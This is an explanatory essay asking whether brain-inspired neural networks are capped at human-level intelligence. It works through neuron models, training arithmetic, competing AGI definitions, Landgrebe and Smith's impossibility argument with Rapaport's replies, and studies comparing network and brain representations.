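# Do Brain-Inspired Architectures Set a Ceiling on Machine Intelligence?

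## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Artificial neural networks are the computing method behind most of today's artificial intelligence, including chatbots and image recognition. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by adjustable connections, an arrangement its inventors took from the nerve cells of the brain. This origin is the basis for an argument that neural networks cannot reach, or at least cannot surpass, human general intelligence, which is the ability to learn and perform the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. The reasoning is that the brain is the original, the machine is the copy, and a copy does not surpass its original.

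Brain-inspired architectures are computing designs whose parts or organisation are drawn, however loosely, from the nervous system. People who think such machines cannot surpass human intelligence usually argue that they inherit the brain's limits along with its design. Those who think the machines cannot even reach it usually argue that engineers left out whatever makes the brain intelligent. Whether either group is right depends largely on what engineers borrowed from the brain and how closely they copied it.

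### From the nerve cell to the network

A neuron receives signals from other neurons across junctions called synapses. Some signals excite it and others inhibit it, and when the excitation is strong enough the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse along its output fibre to other cells. In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a young logician, described this behaviour in logic. Their model neuron was either on or off, and it came on when enough of its excitatory inputs were on and none of its inhibitory ones were. A unit with two excitatory inputs computes AND if its threshold is two and OR if its threshold is one. With enough units, McCulloch and Pitts could build any formula of propositional logic. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) cites the 1943 paper as the original case of neuroscience inspiring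 the networks now prominent in machine learning.

Nothing in a McCulloch–Pitts network learned. Somebody had to choose every connection by hand. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, changed that in the late 1950s with a machine that he called the perceptron. Each connection carried a numerical weight, and Rosenblatt had a rule for correcting the weights after a wrong answer: raise those on the active inputs if the unit should have fired and did not, lower them if it fired when it should have kept quiet. If any setting of the weights sorts all the examples correctly, the rule will find one after a finite number of corrections. (If no setting does, the corrections go on for ever.)

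Today's unit is Rosenblatt's with small changes. It computes

y = f(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

where the xᵢ are the inputs, the wᵢ are the weights, b is a constant, the bias, which shifts the threshold, and f is a fixed function that bends the result. Without the bend a stack of many layers could do no more than a single one. Take three inputs, 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0, with weights 0.8, −0.6 and 0.3 and a bias of −0.5. The products are 0.8, −0.3 and 0.6, which add up to 1.1, and the bias brings this down to 0.6. A common choice of f leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so y = 0.6. The negative weight plays the part of an inhibitory synapse. That is about all the biology there is in it.

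Training sets the weights, usually by gradient descent. This method uses a cost function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones. The training program calculates the slope for each weight, which is the rate at which the cost changes as that weight increases, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the cost. Suppose the unit above should have given 1.0, and the cost is half the squared error. The slope for each weight is the error, −0.4, times the input on that connection, which gives −0.4, −0.2 and −0.8. Subtracting one tenth of each slope changes the weights to 0.84, −0.58 and 0.38 and the bias to −0.46, and the same inputs now give 0.85. Training a large model repeats this step many times, adjusting billions of weights.

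In a network with many layers, the hard part is finding the slopes. Marblestone and colleagues describe the crudest method, called "twiddle", which changes one weight slightly, runs the network again, checks whether the error fell, and moves on to the next weight. Backpropagation, which researchers developed in the 1970s and 1980s, finds all the slopes in one backward pass by applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer from the output to the input. This made networks with many layers trainable. The unit itself came from biology, but according to Marblestone and colleagues, these improvements in setting its weights owe far more to the mathematics of optimisation than to discoveries in neuroscience.

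Training does not change the framework: the type of unit, the wiring, the learning rule and the training signal. Wiring comes in several kinds. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one time step to the next, so its response depends on both the present input and a running summary of what came before. The state at time t is hₜ = f(W·xₜ + U·hₜ₋₁ + b), where W and U are tables of weights. The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017 and which underlies most large language models, does not keep this summary. It takes in a whole stretch of text at once and relates the positions in it through attention, an operation that scores how relevant one position is to another and mixes their contents in proportion. In "the cup fell off the shelf and it broke", attention lets the position of "it" draw on "cup". The attention steps alternate with ordinary layers of units like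 the one computed above. A transformer language model learns by predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, in enormous quantities of text.

The human brain has an estimated 86 billion neurons, and its cortex alone has more than 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses, according to *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"*, an article from the technology company Galois. Neurons are slow compared with electronics. A fast one fires a few hundred times a second, and the average in the cortex is probably closer to once or a few times a second, though estimates vary widely. The brain runs on about 20 watts, the usual textbook value, which is less than many laptops draw under heavy load.

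### What would count as general intelligence

Whether a machine has reached general intelligence depends on the threshold used, and published thresholds differ widely. In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed the Levels of AGI (artificial general intelligence), a scale that grades a system separately on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. The first level, "Emerging", requires only performance equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human's, according to the summary in *Defining AI Agents* (2026). *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a much higher threshold, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores a machine from 0 to 100 per cent on the kind of cognitive test battery that psychologists use on people, and only 100 per cent counts as AGI.

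François Chollet, a computer scientist, would instead measure how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that nobody prepared it for. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that definitions based on performance risk being so loose that existing systems pass trivially, while Chollet's risks being so narrow that it measures only skill at one class of abstract puzzle.

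This looseness shows in a recent dispute, much of which would remain even if everyone agreed about what the machines can do. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, writing that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems exist (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks, the field's standard tests, does not entail general intelligence. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, objected that the known mechanism by which a language model generates text is enough to explain what it does, so nobody need infer intelligence. This objection relies on requirements about how a machine works, which Morris and colleagues deliberately excluded from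 their scale.

"Human-level" is also a poor fixed point. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that abilities vary with the individual, culture, schooling and access to tools, so saying that a machine performs at the level of "a human" does not specify a definite level. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and denies that human cognition is general in any meaningful way. One can accept the first point without the second, because the range of tasks that people can learn can serve as a standard even if people are not good at every conceivable task.

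The strength of the ceiling argument depends largely on the standard for general intelligence. If the standard is an unskilled person's performance, present chatbots make "cannot reach" very hard to defend, and only "cannot pass" remains open to debate. If it is the full versatility of an educated adult, or a person's efficiency in learning something new, "cannot reach" is a serious claim. Anyone who says that neural networks will never have general intelligence should therefore specify which standard they mean, though many do not.

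### Two versions of the argument

The version on which machines take over the brain's limits may be called the inherited-limits version. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Constraints on the brain keep its intelligence from rising far above the present human level.
2. Artificial neural networks copy the design of the brain.
3. Whatever constrains an original also constrains a copy of its design.
4. So the brain's constraints bind artificial neural networks.
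5. So artificial neural networks stop at or near human level.

The opening premise has respectable support. *The Physical Limits to Genius*, in Scientific American, suggested that physics may prevent evolution from making human brains much cleverer. For instance, signals take longer to cross larger brains, and take over a hundred times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. But this evidence is about brains, and the argument relies on premise 3 to extend it to machines. As a general principle, premise 3 is false. A steel copy of a wooden bridge shares the limits that come from the bridge's shape, but not those that come from the wood. So a defender of this version has to show that each limit comes from the design and not the material.

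The other version, the missing-parts version, has a different structure:

1. General intelligence in people depends on certain features of the brain.
2. Artificial neural networks lack those features.
3. Nothing that artificial neural networks have, or could acquire through training or scaling, can substitute for them.
4. So artificial neural networks stop below human level.

Scaling means improving a system by adding parameters (weights and biases), training data or computation while keeping the design much the same. This version of the argument has many advocates. *Why Brains Beat AI*, a post on a personal blog, says that an introductory neuroscience textbook describes hundreds of mechanisms of brain function, and that modern AI mostly exploits only one, the synaptic connection. Galois lists omissions, including the variety of cell types and the physical growth of new connections. Sublime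 argues in *The AI Race* that deep neural networks are poor candidates for AGI because of their many limitations.

Premise 2 is easy to establish, and a long list of absent mechanisms looks impressive, but the argument also needs premise 3, which people who argue this way often leave unstated. Showing that a machine lacks a mechanism doesn't show that it lacks an ability. Galois raises this objection to its own list, noting that the engineers who built the first automobiles to replace horses are unlikely to have worried much about horse physiology. The comparison shows that premise 3 needs separate evidence for each missing part. It doesn't refute the missing-parts version of the argument, because a car replaces a horse only on roads, and nobody had to build a machine that did everything a horse does. The blog post says only that progress may stall if intelligence is a product of more than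 synapses.

The two versions do not support each other, although they are often presented together. Suppose engineers make a working network more like a brain, for example by adding a cell type or learning rule that it lacked. On the missing-parts version, the change should help if the part matters. On the inherited-limits version, it should not help, at least not towards passing human level, because a closer copy can only take on more of the brain's constraints. Passing that level would require moving away from the brain's design. The versions also depend on opposite facts about how closely networks resemble brains. The weaker the resemblance, the less reason there is to expect the brain's limits in a network, and the more candidates there are for a missing part.

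The two explanations are compatible if crude copies fall short of the brain and a perfect copy would match it but go no further. Even then, they cannot both explain the same case. If a particular network has stalled well below human level because it lacks something, inherited limits are not what stopped it. And if engineers could raise a network above human level by departing further from the brain, it would matter little that a perfect copy could not get there.

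### Three kinds of ceiling

The word "ceiling" needs the same treatment. An expressive ceiling is a limit on what a design can compute, however it is trained. Rosenblatt's perceptron had such a ceiling in its simplest form, a single unit. Suppose a unit with two inputs must fire only when exactly one of them is on. It must fire for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, and adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. It must stay off for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, and adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No weights satisfy both conditions, so no amount of training can produce them. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made limits of this sort famous in 1969. Adding a layer removes this one. One hidden unit computes OR, another computes AND, and the output unit fires when the OR unit is on and the AND unit is off.

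A practical ceiling is a level that a design could pass in principle but not with obtainable data, computation or energy. The twiddle method, which nudges one weight at a time, had such a ceiling: given unlimited time, it could train a network of almost any size. Marblestone and colleagues note that nudging all the weights at once ends up learning at about the same rate, because the variance of the resulting estimates grows in proportion to the number of synapses. Backpropagation lifted this ceiling without expanding what the networks could express.

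A human-level ceiling is a limit at the level of human performance, whether its cause is expressive or practical. But most limits of either sort have no reason to fall at that level. Nothing about the arithmetic of a single unit or noisy estimates of slopes singles out human ability, and a limit on a computing design might as easily lie below a mouse's abilities or far above Newton's. Anyone who believes in a ceiling at precisely the human level therefore needs to explain why it falls there. In the inherited-limits version, the explanation is that the same constraints bind brain and machine. The missing-parts version doesn't need such an explanation, because it places the limit at some unspecified point below human level.

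### A stronger relative: Landgrebe and Smith

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, defend a stronger claim than either version, since theirs covers every computer program, whatever inspired its design. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) argued that for mathematical reasons nobody can program a machine to master human dialogue in full generality, and that a machine without that mastery lacks general intelligence. *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2022) extended the claim to intelligence as a whole, and the second edition (2025) keeps the core argument. Simon (2023), reviewing the book, rightly called its master argument original, since it relies on the limits of mathematics, while most people who think that machines will fall short point to some ability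 machines lack.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, has reconstructed the argument in four premises and four conclusions. He is a computer scientist at Smith's own university, and no friend of the conclusion. Slightly reworded, his version is:

1. AI is the application of mathematics to modelling the functions of the human brain.
2. The human brain is a complex system.
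3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
4. It is mathematically impossible to model complex systems in a way that predicts their behaviour.
5. So nobody can engineer a machine whose intelligence equals or exceeds that of human beings.
6. So AGI is impossible.
7. So AGI with more than human powers is impossible.
8. So the Singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence, is impossible.

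Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term. They contrast complex systems with logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. Every computer is a logic system. A complex system, such as an organism or the weather, evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context and has no stable set of possible states. A logic system can emulate a complex one only in part. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares this to the way a weather forecast emulates the weather.

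Landgrebe and Smith's most recent statement, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), rests the formal case on ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one instance of it for a long time yields the same average as looking across many instances at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Across many players, average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a single player who keeps going typically loses about 5 per cent a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. After a hundred rounds, average wealth has grown about 130-fold, while the typical player has about half a per cent of his money left.

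In machine learning, training lowers a network's error on a sample of cases. Low error on the sample reliably indicates low error in use only if the cases met in use come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic and continually produce situations outside any distribution that anyone has sampled. If so, even excellent training results don't guarantee good performance in use. People can still respond adequately to such situations without preparation, and Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as this ability, which is a demanding standard.

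This does not prove impossibility. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, but a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely, so non-ergodicity alone does not make a system impossible to model mathematically. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge this but say that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack the regularity that makes the gamble tractable. That may be true, but their argument then depends on the missing regularity, and they have to show that it is missing from everything intelligence requires. Losing a guarantee also does not mean failing, since a physician trained on last year's patients can treat this year's without one.

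Rapaport objects to each of the four premises. He responds to the first that AI is the study of how much of cognition is computable, and that copying the brain was never its aim. He also points out that the premise is about the brain's *functions*, which something other than a brain might perform. His objection to the second is that Landgrebe and Smith come close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model predictively, in which case premise 4 is true by definition and the real question is whether cognition is complex in that sense. He adds that Thurner, Hanel and Klimek, in a textbook Landgrebe and Smith rely on, describe complex systems as "algorithmic" and reject the idea that they are incomprehensible. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the textbook is referring to processes that run in nature, and that people cannot work out the laws of those processes comprehensively.

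Premise 3 is the part of the argument that bears most directly on brain-inspired machines, and Rapaport's objection to it seems decisive, at least against the premise as he words it. He distinguishes simulation from emulation. One system simulates another's behaviour if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, and emulates it if it also goes through the same internal steps. Two programs that sort lists by different procedures, for example, simulate each other without emulating each other. Rapaport says that most AI researchers want only to simulate human intelligence, and not that of any particular person. Human intelligence covers a range, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within it. If he is right, a proof that nobody can emulate a brain would leave open whether somebody can build a machine as capable as one.

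Rapaport objects to premise 4 by separating two senses of "cannot". There may be no *currently known* mathematical method for modelling complex systems, or no *possible* one. The argument depends on the second claim, but he thinks Landgrebe and Smith give evidence only for the first. They invoke the Halting Problem but offer no proof comparable to Turing's, which showed that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. They appeal instead to physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg, who ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus.

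Rapaport's four objections share the complaint that Landgrebe and Smith ask for perfection. They want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, while he would accept cars that have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. He argues that every model leaves something out, including his own and a brain's, and that a creature that tried to represent everything could not act. He compares their argument to claiming that the only way to the moon is a ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

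Landgrebe and Smith deny that perfection plays any part in their argument. They reply that nobody understands how a foraging parrot masters a situation that is new to it, so nobody has any idea how to produce the required emulation at *any* level of exactness. They add that people's mathematical abilities, which are probably a product of biology, extend only to regularities. This argument is better than the one about perfection, but riskier, because it depends on how good partial models can become. In the 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith grant that large language models are partial models of a complex system and get syntax mostly right. They therefore need a reason why partial models must stop short of what general intelligence requires, and non-ergodicity does not provide one.

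Simon raises a related dilemma about what it means to cope with a complex world. If coping means doing as well as one would with adequate models of that world, then people do not cope, since on Landgrebe and Smith's own view there are no such models. If it means anything less, a machine might cope without them too. Landgrebe and Smith accept the dilemma but say that the argument it damages is not theirs. That may be true of what the book literally says, but they still have to explain what the brain has, if not a model, that no machine could have.

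Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and their 2026 essay addresses the obvious objection that a brain is a physical system and a computer can simulate any physical system. The claim about computers is the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, named after the physicist David Deutsch, who strengthened an older thesis about computation and had a universal quantum computer in mind. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, and that nobody could measure the starting state of some 10²⁶ interacting particles anyway. They respond similarly to the universal approximation theorem, which says that a network with one hidden layer, g(x) = C·σ(A·x + b), where A and C are tables of weights and σ is a nonlinear function, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. They point out that the theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but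 not that training will find them. Both answers are fair. They also argue that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system, and so could not predict an open environment. This asks too much of a simulation, because a living person is also one trajectory of a non-ergodic system and is intelligent without being able to predict an open environment.

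These answers show that Landgrebe and Smith are describing a practical ceiling, as defined above, although they think it is permanent and give mathematical reasons for it. They claim that nobody can obtain the models, parameters and starting conditions needed to compute a complex system's dynamics, but they write that they do not call those dynamics uncomputable once someone knows them. An expressive ceiling would mean that no computer could run the right program even if someone supplied it.

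It also shows that the whole case depends on the assumption that building an intelligent machine first requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith's pessimism has some merit when applied to understanding brains. *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* cites the crustacean stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of thirty-odd neurons. Researchers have its wiring diagram but still cannot fully explain how even small portions of it function. Yet the essay's main point is that building may not have to wait for understanding. Engineers built the first large language models without a theory that predicted what they would say, and they still have none. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that a language model is only a partial model of what people do with words, so its existence proves nothing about general intelligence. Even so,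 it is evidence against the assumption that a predictive model must come first.

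## How much present AI systems resemble the brain

The inherited-limits version assumes that artificial neural networks copy the design of the brain. People who know both fields describe the likeness very differently. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) denies any likeness in its headline. Speakers at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024) said that today's most powerful AI tools rely on algorithms that resemble the human brain in some ways and differ from it in others.

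Much of this disagreement comes from the word "resemble", which can mean three things. A machine's designers may have taken an idea from neuroscience. The machine may share a mechanism with the brain, performing the same operations in the same arrangement. Or its internal representations may be similar, so that patterns of activity inside it correspond to patterns in the brain, whatever operations produced them. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a surveyor's map and a satellite photograph of the same town match street by street, although neither is derived from the other and the methods used to make them have almost nothing in common.

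### Descent

Researchers agree that the founders of AI borrowed from neuroscience, but they disagree about how much later researchers did. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), Renato Duarte, a researcher at the University of Coimbra, studied this question through citations between the two fields, which he treated as evidence that ideas or tools had passed between them. He found that the connection is real and gaining momentum, but narrow. Neuroscience takes mostly tools from AI, and much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. In his view, the recent achievements of AI owe neuroscience "surprisingly little in their actual machinery".

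An older citation study is consistent with this. Frank and colleagues (2019) followed AI research from 1950 onwards and found that early researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones turn to mathematics, according to the abstract reproduced on the blog New Savanna (2024).

Two commentaries in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* series dispute Duarte's reading. One argues that citation graphs may underestimate the influence of neuroscience, and that a less quantitative way to trace it is to follow the people who carried ideas between the fields. The argument has some merit, because authors stop citing an idea once everybody uses it. Hardly anyone who trains a language model cites McCulloch and Pitts for the notion of a unit that sums its inputs. Some neuroscientists also moved into AI. Demis Hassabis took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience before he co-founded the AI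 company DeepMind. David Sussillo, whom The Transmitter interviewed for *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), is a computational neuroscientist who spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. But such careers are weak evidence that neuroscience shaped the design of AI systems, because a neuroscientist at a technology company may mostly do ordinary engineering.

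The other commentary argues that the rising absolute number of neuro-inspired AI papers shows substantial influence, and that many design choices in current tools parallel purported properties of the brain. But the number of these papers can rise while their share of all AI papers falls. If they went from 100 in 1,000 to 300 in 10,000, their number would triple while their share fell from 10 per cent to 3 per cent.

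An AI technique can resemble something in the brain without having been borrowed from it. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, a January 2025 essay in The Transmitter, attributes several principles to neuroscience, including dropout, which switches off random units during training. The essay compares dropout to synaptic failure, the frequent failure of real synapses to pass on a signal. But Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues motivated the method in *Dropout* (2014) with a theory about the role of sex in evolution. The essay also compares regularisation, which often means penalising large weights, to the way neurons keep their average activity steady, but statisticians were penalising large coefficients long before anyone trained a deep network.

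Even if the commentaries are right that AI owes a large debt to neuroscience, it would not follow that AI systems inherit the brain's limits. In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann outlined the architecture of the modern digital computer in a report whose only citation was to the 1943 paper by McCulloch and Pitts. He devoted a whole chapter to whether the proposed machine was sufficiently brain-like, according to another essay in The Transmitter. The ordinary computer therefore descends from neuroscience about as directly as the neural network does, yet it does long division much faster than the brain.

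### Mechanism

A shared mechanism is a better reason to expect a shared limit, and present AI systems do share some mechanisms with the brain. The most important is storing information in the strengths of connections, which the January 2025 essay in The Transmitter calls a foundational tenet of neuroscience. Practically every artificial neural network, including transformers, stores information this way.

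Convolution, the operation behind most image recognition of the 2010s, also borrows from the brain. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described "simple cells" in the visual cortex. Each responds to light in a particular place on the retina, and typically has an excitatory region with an inhibitory one beside it. A convolutional layer works similarly, applying a small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image. Take the filter (−1, 1) and a row of four pixels with brightness 0, 0, 1, 1. Applied to each neighbouring pair, the filter gives 0, 1, 0, and the 1 marks the edge between dark and light. But the layer uses the same weights at every position, while each cell in the cortex has its own synapses, and neuroscientists know of no process that copies their strengths from one cell to the next.

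The transformer departs much further. Its central operation, attention, has the formula

softmax(QKᵀ / √d)V

At each position in the text the network holds a list of numbers, its activity vector. Three tables of learned weights turn that vector into three others, called the query, the key and the value. Q, K and V collect these for all positions, one row each, and d is the length of a query or key. Consider an input of only two tokens (words or word fragments), "cup" and "it", with d = 2 and these invented numbers:

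| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (4, 0) |
| it | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |

To update "it", the network compares the query for "it" with each key by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. This gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 for "cup" and 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 for "it". Dividing by √2, which keeps scores from growing too large as vectors get longer, gives about 2.12 and 0.71. The softmax then turns these scores into proportions by raising the constant e to the power of each, which gives 8.34 and 2.03, and dividing each result by their total, which gives 0.80 and 0.20. The output for "it" is the values mixed in these proportions, 0.80 × (4, 0) + 0.20 × (0, 2), or about (3.2, 0.4), so most of what the position of "it" now holds came from "cup". The position of "cup" keeps its own value, (4, 0), because a model that predicts text doesn't let a position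 receive information from later ones.

In an ordinary layer, training fixes the proportions in which a unit mixes its inputs, but in attention it fixes only the three tables. The proportions of 0.80 and 0.20 depend on the words and would change with a different first word. The essay's main objection to calling this brain-like is that most operations in neural networks multiply an activity vector by a table of weights, whereas attention multiplies activity by activity. It does this twice, first multiplying queries by keys and then multiplying the values by the resulting proportions. A synapse is well suited to the ordinary kind of multiplication, because its strength is a stored number that scales an incoming signal. For neurons to compute attention directly, signals from one group of cells would have to rescale signals from another, pair by pair, at each new input, which the essay considers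 "awkward" to implement. It also calls the name misleading, because cognitive neuroscientists use "attention" for selective processing guided by expectation or by will.

Some researchers see more resemblance between transformers and the brain than the essay does. In *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2022) showed that a transformer with recurrent position signals is closely related mathematically to existing models of the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. Attention might therefore describe something a brain does. The transformer is still not a copy of the hippocampus, because its inventors did not derive it from that region and the transformers in common use lack recurrent position signals.

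The essay's other objections concern time. A transformer lacks the internal dynamics that recurrent networks share with brain circuits. It tags each token with its place in the sequence, which records order but not duration. The essay notes that ChatGPT cannot follow an instruction to wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada unless it calls outside code. A transformer also lacks a working memory of the usual kind. After producing a word, it adds the word to the input and processes the longer text, so the input serves as its memory.

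This last claim is slightly too strong as a description of current practice. Engineers normally store the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and one could call that store a state. But it grows with the text and keeps a separate entry for every token, whereas a recurrent network's state has a fixed size and blends everything that came before. These systems still differ from a brain in this respect, although "no memory" does not quite describe the difference.

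These departures from biology helped. Training a recurrent network sends an error signal back through every time step. If each step shrinks the signal by a tenth, only about 0.00003 of it remains after a hundred steps, and if each step enlarges it by a tenth, it grows nearly fourteen-thousandfold. The essay credits the transformer's way of encoding position with avoiding this problem. A decade ago, brain-inspired recurrent networks seemed the way forward for language, but the less brain-like transformer overtook them. This one episode can't settle whether resembling the brain helps or hinders in general, but it fits poorly with the idea that AI advances by copying the brain ever more closely. Researchers are now returning to designs that resemble recurrent networks, partly because transformers use so much energy, but the essay points out that these designs also rely on operations better suited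 to digital computers than to neurons.

### Similar representations

A network that works unlike a brain may still develop similar internal patterns. To test for this, researchers usually show the same pictures or sentences to a person (or a monkey) and to a network, and record the activity of both. They use part of the data to fit a formula that predicts each brain measurement as a weighted sum of the network's unit activities, then test the formula on the rest. A brain does not respond identically to the same sentence twice, so they often report the score as a share of the variation that a model could possibly explain.

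In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 language models with brain recordings of people processing sentences, and reported that the best transformers predicted nearly all of the explainable variation. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting the brain recordings. On the face of it, training alone had made a design with little neuroscience in its central operation brain-like in some way.

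In *What are large language models mapping to in the brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) re-examined three of the datasets behind such results and found a simpler explanation for much of the success. Brain activity drifts slowly, so measurements taken close together resemble each other. If researchers shuffle the sentences of a passage before dividing them into a fitting part and a test part, measurements taken close together end up in both. With the data split this way, a feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did, and accounted for most of the variation they had explained. Untrained networks, with random weights, had also scored surprisingly well, but the length of a sentence and its position in the passage were enough to account for their scores. The study does not rule out similarities between language models and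 the brain, but it shows that a high score may have little to do with language.

Other researchers train networks directly on brain recordings. IBM's *The brain in the machine* describes TRIBE v2, a Meta system trained on recordings of people watching films, listening to speech and reading text. It can predict responses to new material and, in some cases, the responses of people whose recordings were not in its training data. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (2026) reported a study in *Nature* by Benjamin Cowley and colleagues, who recorded from the visual cortex of macaques looking at natural images. Their large network outperformed competing models by more than 30 per cent, and they then compressed it to about a thousandth of its size. In the smaller version, they could see how the units worked. All of them broke images down into features such as edges and colours, then combined these in different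 ways. One group of cells in the visual area V4, for instance, responded most strongly to dots.

Both are considerable achievements, but neither supports the premise about present AI systems. If researchers fit a network to a monkey's neurons and the fitting goes well, the network will resemble those neurons, but this doesn't show whether a chatbot does. The method is also controversial as brain science. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists are divided over whether models that predict brain responses will help explain how brains work.

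An experiment at Peking and Tsinghua universities combined the two kinds of work. According to Finance.ua's *Дослідники використали активність людського мозку, щоб покращити логіку ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, the researchers gave ten language models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the same logic problems that people had solved in a brain scanner. They found partial similarity between the models' activity and that of brain areas involved in reasoning. They then used the human patterns to nudge the models' internal activity as the models worked, which improved results by as much as 13 percentage points in some experiments. If the gain comes from the brain data specifically, it favours the missing-parts version, but confirming that would require testing whether equally strong nudges from another source fail to produce the gain.

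#### The case of grid cells

The most instructive dispute about representations concerns navigation. Each grid cell, in a region next to the hippocampus, fires when an animal is at any point of a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Neuroscientists think these cells help with path integration, which is tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. Someone who walks three steps east and four north can use path integration to work out that he is five steps from the start.

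Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks on this task and found grid-like units. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the theory, notes that these grids were often square. Other groups obtained hexagonal grids, two of them in networks designed with separate modules (groups of grid cells with a common spacing). Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, reported grid cells in networks that navigated by vision, "under a proper setting of training parameters", and grid-like behaviour in networks whose task had nothing to do with space. These results do not establish that any network that learns to navigate will rediscover the brain's solution.

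Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* by training more than 11,000 networks on path integration, with many different architectures and settings. Nearly 90 per cent learned the task, but only about a tenth of those developed possible grid cells, even counting networks with a single such unit. Whether grid cells appeared depended heavily on the experimenters' choices, above all on how they encoded the position that the network had to report. One encoding that produced them gave each target cell a peak of activity at its preferred place and a dip in a ring around it, a shape that Schaeffer and colleagues considered biologically unrealistic. Defenders of the original results replied that existing theory already predicts which settings yield grids. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it also means that training on the task alone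 is not enough to produce grid cells.

The 2026 review is more favorable to the networks but does not overturn the finding. It explains that requiring position to be coded efficiently can by itself produce hexagonal grids, whose axes point in different directions, and that adding path integration aligns the axes. Yet the review also reports that no trained model has shown the mechanism found in hand-built models of the circuit, which relies on "conjunctive" cells, sensitive to movement or heading as well as to place. So a network can acquire the brain's ability without its representation, and networks that do acquire the representation have not been shown to use the brain's mechanism. A shared ability or a similar-looking pattern is therefore not enough to infer a shared limit.

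#### Whether better systems are more brain-like

If intelligence required working like the brain, one would expect machines to become more brain-like as they improve. In vision, they did at first. Yamins and colleagues found in 2014 that the better a network recognised objects, the better it predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway primates use to recognise them. Several groups have since tested whether the trend has continued.

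In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained over 600 networks from scratch under controlled conditions, varying the number of parameters and the amount of training data. They compared each network with recordings from four successive areas of the visual pathway and with behaviour in object recognition. Increasing scale improved the match with both at first, but the match with the brain then levelled off while the match with behaviour kept improving. They conclude that scaling current designs might suffice to match human behaviour on core object recognition, but will not yield better models of the brain's visual pathway.

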